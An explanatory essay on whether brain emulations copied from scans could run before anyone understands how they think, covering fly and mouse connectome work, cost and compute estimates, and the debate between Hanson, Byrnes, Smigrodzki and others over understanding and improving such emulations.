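# Black-box brain emulations: whether minds copied from brain scans could be understood and deliberately improved

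## What a brain emulation is and how far the work has come

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would preserve a brain, scan it in very fine detail and run the result as software. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Writers disagree over whether an emulation could run before anyone understood how it thinks. If it could, it would be a black box, because its makers could inspect every part of it without being able to explain its thinking. They might want to work out how it thinks, and perhaps to make it more intelligent. Whether they could do either depends partly on what the emulation includes.

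The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. A neuron gathers input from other neurons, and when enough arrives at once it fires, sending a brief pulse (a spike) down a long fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases a chemical onto the next cell. Some synapses make the next neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. For decades the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm with 302 neurons.

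Neuroscientists often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation also reproduces the chain of causes behind those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write very much like the diarist. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

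The main scientific uncertainty is how detailed the "chosen level" must be. Modeling neurons and synapses may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, non-neuronal cells, or the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a matter for experiment. They also separate the definition from quality, so a poor model can still count as an emulation.

### What goes into one

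A working emulation needs a scan, unit models and update rules.

The scan records which neurons connect to which in one brain at one moment, and the number and kinds of synapses between them. Laboratories get this information from dead tissue, which they fix chemically, cut into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from image to image while people correct its mistakes. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, estimates in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the corrections take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Electron microscope images also show shape but very little chemistry, so they do not reveal which receptors are at a synapse. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel to up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses and fluorescent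 dyes can mark particular proteins.

A unit model is a set of equations for how one small part of the brain, such as a neuron or a synapse, responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. The most common simple one is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ · dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ the resting value it leaks back towards, τ the time the leak takes, and I the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More elaborate models divide the cell into several compartments and follow the channels that let charged atoms through its membrane. Researchers set the adjustable numbers in all these equations by recording living neurons, but the recordings are limited. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's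 neurons and roughly 1% of a mouse's.

Update rules govern how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years, which is the basis of learning and memory. They are the least known of the three. Finding a rule requires observing the same tissue before and after a change, but imaging at synaptic resolution destroys the tissue. Researchers can watch neurons change in a dish, but those conditions differ greatly from a working brain. Medical evidence hints that the rules must be quite exact. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, yet a small molecule such as a benzodiazepine can impair their ability to form new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore talk sensibly on its first day but become less like the original person over the following months.

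Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording activity, mapping structure and modelling. Recording and mapping supply the data, though they show only a little of how synapses change. Modelling covers both unit models and update rules. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, says a minimal emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing as fine as individual spikes. It does not list learning as a requirement. Schons, writing alone, says any viable emulation must also include activity-driven changes in wiring, hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and adds that no existing model has all the features he requires.

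### Where the work stands in late 2026

Progress falls off steeply with the size of the brain. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, ten times over | basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way in 2025 | single circuits and reflexes |
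| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, both sexes | whole brain, simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | whole cortex, wired from databases |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | all neurons, with largely guessed wiring |

The newest complete map is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in *Cell* on 3 September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers about 166,700 neurons in 11,710 cell types. The tracing took the equivalent of one person working for 44 years, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped to lead the project. Earlier adult maps covered either the brain or the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.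 This one joins the two through an intact neck, so a researcher can follow a path from the eye to the leg.

A connectome is a static map, and attempts to turn one into a running simulation have drawn more attention than the maps themselves. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced it as a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain what the percentage measured. Two days later the company explained how the simulation worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is a published model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, wired according to an earlier, female connectome. The body is a published physics model with 87 joints. The two exchange signals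 every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and activity spreads through the network. The software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which real flies have more than a thousand. Two of the neurons it reads control steering, and another sets forward speed.

Separate controllers, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, turn the brain model's commands into leg movements, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should act. The brain model itself therefore determines little of what happens below the neck. The model also includes the fly's visual system, but Eon Systems concedes that it is somewhat "decorative" and has little influence so far on what the fly does.

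To test how much a model's behaviour depends on its wiring, a group at the University of Washington under Bing Wen Brunton attached a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, thinks that almost any random network trained this way might produce a walking fly. According to the article, Eon used reinforcement learning, whereas the company describes imitation learning, but in both accounts the gait came from training. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

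Shiu's own earlier work is better evidence for the role of wiring. In 2024 he and his colleagues gave every neuron in the fly brain identical settings and set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. They then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons. According to Schons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming, with most of the virtual brain silenced so that it would not interfere. The result is narrow, but it needed no trained controller and suggests that wiring alone determines much of a fly's simpler behaviour.

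The release of the male connectome set off a second wave of demonstrations, in which hobbyists had simulated fly brains play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber* and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the ones whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of them lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had memorized a single track and made little use of what it saw. Others put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or let training alter the connectome itself, so the fly's wiring hardly matters.

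Mineault's deeper objection is that a connectome leaves out information that a model needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the current each synapse passes, its delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies or fit them. He also points out that fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next and that wiring drives most of their behaviour, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies is therefore a weak guide to people, whose individual memories and skills an emulation would have to preserve.

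Most present models cannot learn, because their synapses stay fixed at their starting values. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly has no rules for changing its synapses and cannot form long-term memories. The most advanced worm models also have fixed connections. Such a model can respond to a stimulus and perhaps behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but nobody could teach it anything. The field has good wiring maps of a few very small animals, rough unit models, and almost no update rules.

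In mice, researchers have so far mapped only pieces of the brain. A consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, containing more than half a billion connections. The map is especially valuable because the researchers had first recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched video clips (Princeton University, 2025). The US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to map the whole mouse brain. Its intermediate goal, according to Schons, is to map about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028.

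The largest mouse model dates from November 2025, when the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners simulated nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. The institute's announcement (Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*) loosely describes it as a virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex. The team built the model from the institute's databases of cell types and connections, as GeekWire reported, so it resembles mouse cortex in general rather than any particular mouse's.

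The same applies even more strongly to the one attempt at human scale. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. It showed that computers can hold that many neurons, but it has very little to do with the thoughts of the man who was scanned.

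### Estimates for a human brain

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, and the Allen Institute repeated that range in May 2026. If that works, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says that either could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

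The human figure relies on prices that do not yet exist. Schons extrapolates from today's microscopes and storage and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. Proofreading a rodent neuron now costs around $1,000, while a $1 billion human connectome would require a total cost of one cent per neuron. Prices have already fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals, and Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts the human share of proofreading by a factor of about 80, but a further drop of five orders of magnitude is still a lot to assume.

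Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A copy of a particular person, with that person's memories and character, would come later, if at all.

Running an emulation would be expensive too. A detailed 2026 estimate is that a single human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre processor), costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and running at no more than about five times human speed. The calculation starts from the more detailed of two human models in the data behind the 2025 survey, with five compartments per neuron and 10,000 time steps per second. Updating every synapse at every time step would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them spent on synapses. But cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those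 updates would happen when no spike had arrived. If the software updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the arithmetic shrinks enough that memory becomes the limit. The state of every synapse, including the data it needs to learn, fills 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

Holding 3 petabytes would take 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is already near the top of the range, so the lower figures assume that engineers can compress the synapse data further. Newer chips would also reduce the number needed, since Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and about 10,000 of those would hold the same data. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, then at the central figure of 20,000 chips, an hour of work from one emulated person would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on how fast the emulation runs. A senior professional might charge $200 for the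 same hour.

The speed limit has a different cause, which is that all the chips must finish one time step before any can begin the next. Each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so at five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each one needs about 11 microseconds to update its own 4.3 million neurons, which leaves a little time for passing spikes between chips. At ten times human speed, each step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The time chips spend waiting for one another is missing from Andregg's argument that uploads could keep pace with AI because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. Better chips and networks would raise the speed limit, and so would a simpler model of the neuron, if it proved faithful. If faithful behaviour depends instead on molecular detail inside each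 synapse, all of these estimates are too low.

Most people who write about these dates expect human-level AI to come before the first human brain emulation. The 2026 costing puts human-level AI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date of the late 2040s. Such AI could take over tracing neurons and much of the experimental design, but it could not make tissue grow faster. Neurons grown for measuring update rules take one to three months to mature. Somebody would also have to scan and test at least one mouse before risking a human brain, and the human scan would take months more. The costing estimates six months for the whole sequence if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. If human-level AI does come first, whoever first tries to read or edit an emulated human mind will have help from AI at least as capable as a human neuroscientist.

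## Why a brain might be copied without being understood

People call a system a black box either because they can't see inside it or because they can't explain how it works even though they can see every part. A sealed amplifier is the first kind, since an engineer can observe only what goes in and what comes out. The operators of a brain emulation could pause it, read the voltage of any neuron or the strength of any synapse, and save the whole state to disk. It would still be a black box in the second sense if nobody could explain its thinking in terms of what its parts are for.

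For example, anyone who has a compiled computer program can read every byte and run it perfectly, but without the source code they may have no idea how it works.

"Understanding a brain" can mean understanding its parts, its circuits or its design. Understanding the parts means being able to predict how a neuron or synapse will respond to its inputs and how it will change with use. Understanding a circuit means knowing what job a group of neurons does, such as keeping track of which way the animal is facing. Understanding the design means knowing how all the circuits together produce speech or reasoning, and what would happen if they were arranged differently. Every emulation requires an understanding of the parts, because its unit models and update rules describe how those parts respond and change. Writers disagree about how much knowledge of circuits and design is also needed.

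### The porting argument

Robin Hanson, now an economist, had spent nine years in AI research when he argued that the parts are enough. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that computers become powerful enough to run a brain before anyone knows how to write software as intelligent as one. Given such computers, his argument needs three premises:

1. The brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, which interact in a limited number of ways. People can find a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others.
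2. People can take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its internal state and its connections.
3. Brain states are stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the unit models leave the general behaviour of the whole intact.

A computer running all the unit models together, wired as in the scan, will therefore act like the original person, even if nobody knows why.

Hanson compares copying a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine. A programmer who knows the language can translate a program line by line without understanding what it does. Writing a new program to do the same job would require that understanding, and Hanson likens AI research to writing the new program.

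Emulating a brain is like translating a computer program in that both can be done piece by piece. Translating a line of code requires only the rules of the language, just as simulating a neuron requires only its unit model and its neighbours. But neurons don't come with manuals as programming languages do. A programmer can also check a translation by running the old and new programs side by side. Because the scan destroys the brain, engineers can compare the emulation only with what somebody recorded beforehand.

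If Hanson is right, the first emulations would be about as opaque as an emulation can be, because their makers would understand the individual parts but almost nothing about how those parts work together.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) adopted most of this argument, with qualifications, in *Whole Brain Emulation*, their roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's parts and the local rules that change them from moment to moment. They think people could have all of that and still not see how it produces intelligence. But they also write that nobody could build an emulation without some functional understanding, because researchers need theories to recognise which data matter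 and some grasp of high-level behaviour to tell whether the result works. So they expect a project to succeed with a broad knowledge of low-level processes and far less than a full theory of the mind.

How much researchers must understand about a brain to emulate it depends on the level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has eleven levels. At the top, the modeller describes the brain as a set of computing modules, which requires knowing what each one computes. Towards the bottom, the modeller tracks individual molecules, which requires much less knowledge of how brains compute but far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take around 10⁴³ operations a second, against 10¹⁸ for a network of simple spiking neurons. More computing power can therefore make up for some gaps in researchers' understanding. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants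 guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. The upper end of that range needs about 10²⁵ operations a second.

### Whether the premises hold

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson returned to the premise about units. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could pick out those quantities and ignore the rest. He concludes that people will understand signalling in brain cells in great detail "within a millennium at the most".

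This is decent evidence that such models exist, but much weaker evidence that people will find them before they understand circuits, since a thousand years leaves plenty of time for both. The artificial ears and eyes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their designers knew what ears and eyes are for, and nobody knows that about most of the cortex.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes a related point in *Everything and More* (2022). Emulation is attractive because it seems not to require understanding the brain, but its advocates promise to copy only the "relevant" properties, and someone has to decide which those are. A belief may be whatever plays a certain role in reasoning and action, in which case copying the role copies the belief. Mandelbaum doubts that the same is true of the experience of seeing green, so he thinks the right level of detail depends on which theory of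 consciousness is true. This worry is less serious for an emulation that only has to behave like the original, since its behaviour can show which details mattered.

The premise about scanning is weaker, since it covers each unit's internal state as well as its wiring. The worm's complete wiring diagram has not been enough to reproduce its brain activity. In an article from the McGovern Institute, one MIT researcher wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Hanson's argument could accommodate these additions as part of a better scan, but it is hard to know when the scan would include everything needed.

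Stability is the subtlest premise, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it a mathematical form. Treat the brain as a state x that changes by some rule f in response to inputs I, and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model could meet these definitions strictly, because networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic. In a chaotic network, even the smallest difference in starting state eventually grows until the two histories have nothing in common.

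But real brains function despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then diverge from the original no more than the original might have diverged through noise alone.

Sandberg and Bostrom say emulation would also be infeasible without what they call scale separation, a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Computers have it, since a programmer can ignore the exact currents in a chip. Turbulent fluids do not, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small eddies. It is not known whether brains have it at a convenient level. Stimulating a single neuron can influence a rat's decision about what it has felt, so small events sometimes affect behaviour.

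A brain could also easily tolerate noise without tolerating errors in its update rules. Noise pushes a synapse up one moment and down the next, so much of it cancels out, whereas a mistake in an update rule pushes every synapse of that type in the same direction every time the rule applies. The 2026 costing treats the update rules as the critical uncertainty largely for this reason, and compares the effect of slightly wrong rules to long-term drug exposure. The emulated person would be recognisable, but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

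Evidence from living people suggests that small changes in cell chemistry can add up to differences in how they think and feel. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotion, and lost sleep disrupts the protein production that helps to fix memories. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) adds the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory. Genetic studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of places in the genome linked to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect. An emulation with the wrong rules for cell chemistry might fare even worse than a person on a drug, because the errors could push it into states that no living brain can reach.

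All of this raises the standard for "good enough", but it doesn't refute the porting argument. Hanson himself expected that models that were not quite good enough would go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to making AI safe, doubts that anyone can meet this standard without first understanding the brain well enough to write its algorithms as a program. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) begins by contrasting two kinds of source code. Hanson's emulation would be an enormous list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each. An emulation built by reverse engineering would look more like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables.

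His best example concerns breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This pattern is easy to describe, but explaining it from the properties of the cells took decades. Gareth Leng and others had a working model in 2008, twenty years after experiments had shown that oxytocin acts within the brain. The cells turned out to coordinate by releasing oxytocin and a second kind of signal from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These chemicals then spread through the surrounding tissue. A modeller who assumed that signals travel only from axon to dendrite across synapses would have modelled every cell involved incorrectly.

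A laboratory can also measure a neuron carefully and still miss what it does. An animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after days. A 2015 study traced the effect to two chemical processes in the insular cortex. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one winds down after three hours and the other after eight. Somebody who recorded those neurons and assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would get data that made no sense. Byrnes concedes that nobody needs an emulation with food aversions, but he suspects that similar slow processes help people to pick up a line of thought from earlier in the day.

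Byrnes is less convincing on the lobster. About thirty neurons drive the rhythms of its stomach, and after decades of work on their wiring, researchers still cannot fully explain how the rhythms arise. Byrnes takes this from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he has not checked it. Much of the passage is about a failure to explain, but emulation in Hanson's sense does not require an explanation. If researchers could reproduce the lobster's rhythms without being able to explain them, that would be a small black-box emulation. The oxytocin case is stronger evidence because the reproduction itself took twenty years.

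The disagreement behind these examples is about how many kinds of parts and circuits the brain has. Porting saves effort if the brain builds many kinds of circuit from few kinds of parts. Byrnes suspects that it has about as many kinds of parts as kinds of circuit. The thalamus, for example, has junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. Many receptors also set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time. As for circuits, he argues that the number of distinct kinds cannot exceed the low thousands, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body.

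The gene count also limits how complex the parts can be, though, since the same genes have to specify them. Evidence from the fly so far supports Hanson. The male fly's nervous system has thousands of cell types, yet Philip Shiu's fly model did reasonably well with identical settings for every neuron. Cell types can differ in their wiring without needing different equations. However, the model succeeded on simple reflexes, and it leaves out hormones and slow chemistry, which Byrnes's examples mostly involve.

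One reader of the essay took the 302-neuron worm as a sign that human emulation is hopelessly far off. Byrnes countered that the researcher known as davidad, who had worked on emulating the worm, was still hopeful about a crash programme for humans. Another reader, who had taken part in a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading", proposed to skip the neuroscience. Researchers would record a living mouse with cameras and sensors and train an artificial neural network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The result would also be opaque, and neuroscience would be of little help in understanding it because its parts would not correspond to parts of a brain. It would also probably count as a simulation rather than an emulation. A third reader distrusted any such shortcut, arguing that only a model built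 up from neurons could be relied on to keep the details nobody had thought of.

Byrnes would prefer an emulation that no one could interpret. If the file ran a kind, clever person and broke whenever anyone altered it, he thinks it would be fairly safe, because people could run many copies but could not easily turn it into something more dangerous. However, he expects the first emulation to be partly readable. Engineers would understand its learning algorithms, while the person's memories, beliefs and desires would still be stored in what he calls "giant illegible databases of numbers".

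Ken Hayworth is a neuroscientist who builds machines for slicing and imaging brains. His 2012 paper, *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping*, uses a model of the mind from cognitive science to work out what a scan must capture. The model suggests that what makes a person unique is mainly digital and is stored redundantly in the pattern of synapses. If so, Hanson's premise about stability holds for memories at least, since redundant digital storage survives small errors. But Hayworth needs a theory of the mind to reach that conclusion, and an emulation built on his plan would come with that theory. *Superintelligence 18*, notes for a reading group on one of Bostrom's books, lists as an open question whether the first working emulation will follow Hayworth's route or the one in the 2008 roadmap.

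### Repairing an emulation without a theory

Byrnes says that until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, its makers have a bad model and don't know how to fix it. As a partial answer, Linssen and Koene propose judging an emulation by a large set of tests. Some compare patterns of activity, such as how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, and how closely neurons fire in sync. Others are psychological tests of memory, planning, language and movement, and questions about the person's past. The aim is to match the original, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should also struggle to read.

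The same tests could guide repairs. Suppose an emulated woman talks normally but does much worse than before the scan on the N-back task, in which she watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. The engineers can look for the cause and a fix without knowing how working memory works. They first reload a saved copy of her state and repeat the test with shorter time steps and more precise numbers. If her score recovers, the arithmetic was too coarse. Linssen and Koene describe a similar fault, in which long time steps make simulated neurons fire together when they should not, and the false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter. If her score stays low, the engineers can replace one type of neuron with a more detailed version, one region at a time, and see which change helps.

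Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest working in the opposite direction, starting with the most detailed model available and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. They would test the scanning software separately by growing a simulated network, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking whether the software can recover its known wiring.

This is an advantage over ordinary neuroscience, where nobody can rewind an animal and change one thing. But trying variants can reveal a fault only if one of them corrects it. The oxytocin researchers had a clear test, whether there was a pulse every few minutes, and still took two decades to find a mechanism that nobody had thought to include. A model can also pass a test for the wrong reasons, as when a worm's connectome, after enough training, made a fly's body walk. Linssen and Koene accept that even a thorough set of tests is necessary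 but not sufficient.

Being uploaded would probably change anyone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene see a case for testing an emulation straight afterwards, before those changes confuse the results. But a test that early would miss damage from wrong update rules, which takes time to appear. Checking for slow drift would take months of the emulated person's life for every variant, and each failed variant might be a suffering person.

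Trial and error should therefore work well for arithmetic and for neurons' fast responses, where a test takes minutes, but it looks much less effective for learning.

### Whether brain-like AI would come first

Researchers who set out to copy a brain might learn enough along the way to build AI instead. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that anyone who understood the brain at a high level could probably use that knowledge to make AI. They thought partial success might be enough, for instance if someone could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules as a general learning system.

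Critics have since used this to argue against emulation research as a whole. Some features of the brain will be much easier to model than others, so progress will be uneven. An AI company needs only the features that make brains good at learning and reasoning, not a person's childhood memories or an accurate model of their hormones. Those features are therefore likely to be ready before a complete emulation. Any method that can copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, probably years earlier. And if emulators fill gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it performs well, they will tend to find components that work but may differ from the person's own.

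Critics argue that brain emulation research could give AI companies useful ideas. A project could try to avoid this by copying the brain without studying how it works, but in practice it would need partial models to test its methods, and an AI company would want those models. Few ideas seem to have passed from emulation research into AI so far, which weakens the critics' argument. They reply that emulation has not yet advanced enough to offer much worth taking. At least one well-funded company, Flourish, already hopes to find the brain's core algorithm.

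Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", has also leaned towards thinking that people will understand the brain's algorithms before they emulate one. Byrnes thinks that if reverse-engineered emulations did come before other brain-like AI, the lead would last a couple of years at most, because people would soon start experimenting with the published algorithms. In either case, people would already know roughly how brains learn when the first human emulation appeared, so they could understand its design but not its contents.

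AI that owes little to neuroscience may well arrive before any of this, which would make the outcome harder to predict. Such AI might work out the brain's design and produce an emulation that people can understand. It might equally fit millions of unit models by brute force and produce one that no human can explain. One of Byrnes's readers suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain and scramble the finished emulation so that nobody could modify it, then deleting the AI. The emulation would then be a black box on purpose, as a safety measure.

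Schons values emulations for nearly the opposite reason. He wants to use them as scientific instruments for discovering how brains compute. This makes sense only if emulations can run before anyone knows how brains compute, and if a complete recording of a working brain would help people find out.

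## How hard a fully recorded brain would be to understand

An emulation would stay a black box until somebody worked out how its parts produce its thinking, and people disagree about how long that would take. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a post to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2016) compared understanding a brain to deciphering old software. Suppose a programmer receives dozens of financial programs written decades ago, all doing similar jobs, as compiled object code without the source. The programs are also "spaghetti", meaning that almost any part may depend on any other. Extracting one clean, general financial program from them would be very hard, and Hanson thinks extracting a generic mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason. Much of Hanson's *The Age of Em* depends on this, since it assumes people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise an emulation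 usefully, beyond a limited set of small changes.

Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years searching unsuccessfully for genes that help wire the brain, replied that brains should be easier to take apart than old software. Human brains differ only slightly from one another, he argued, while programs come in many languages and styles. Brains are also divided into parts with separate jobs. Whole scientific disciplines have described the brain, whereas a program may contain only a few comments from its author, and those disciplines would know far more by the time anyone could emulate a brain. Most importantly, a brain organises itself from experience according to a small number of principles instead of being written line by line, so anyone who knew those principles could build a generic mind.

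Hanson answered that some software learns too, and that old statistics programs would be just as hard to decipher as financial ones. He said Smigrodzki did not know whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, whether all their parts use the same "language", or whether a few principles would work without much more detail. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Hanson, since neither man had a way to measure how tangled a brain is.

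Smigrodzki's one concrete example was the brain-machine interface. With a few hundred electrodes and some software, engineers can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Smigrodzki concluded that it must be possible to divide a brain usefully without access to every cell. Hanson dismissed this as a single data point. The example is also weak because engineers usually fit the software to recorded signals until it predicts the intended movement, which they can do without knowing how the brain plans a movement.

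The two had argued about the same thing that March, partly over what it would mean to understand "most" of a brain. In his post *How Good 99% Brains?*, Hanson distinguishes the amount of code in each part of a program from the computing resources that part uses. In a video game, a short routine for drawing the screen may take most of the processor's time, while thousands of lines of rules take hardly any. Hanson thinks the volume of a brain region is more like processor time than lines of code. Researchers who understood the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might therefore understand 1% of its code or less. They might understand 99% of the volume and still be a long way from building anything as useful as a whole brain.

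Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and that genes fix their wiring in detail. But he thought the cortex probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm in many similar modules. In a later message, he wrote that the tangled parts "are not important for being smart", so an AI designer could leave them alone.

Smigrodzki also listed his evidence that intelligence resides in the cortex. Damage there can take away arithmetic, speech or the ability to recognise objects, whereas a small injury to the brainstem can take away movement or sensation but leave higher functions intact. In brain imaging, most activity associated with thinking appears in the cortex. Primates also differ from one another much more in the cortex than in the brainstem. This is good evidence about where thinking happens, but it doesn't show that the cortex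 is simple. Cortical functions are located in much the same places in nearly everyone, and some people who lose the ability to recognise faces never regain it. Both facts would be surprising if the cortex were just one general learning algorithm.

The tangled parts of the brain may also matter for reasons other than intelligence. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Somebody might be able to ignore the hypothalamus when making an emulation cleverer, but not when trying to work out what the emulation would do with its intelligence.

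### What the size of the genome implies

Arithmetic gives some support to Smigrodzki's "small number of principles". The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, and the whole genome carries at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

A full list of the brain's wiring would be far longer. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and the list is sorted by the neuron that sends the signal. For each synapse, the list must give the receiving neuron, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36.3. If the strength of the synapse takes another 5 bits, the total is

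10¹⁴ × 41 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's synapses would take up about 500 terabytes, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the list would be 16,000 times too long for the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and the rest of the detail must come from experience and chance.

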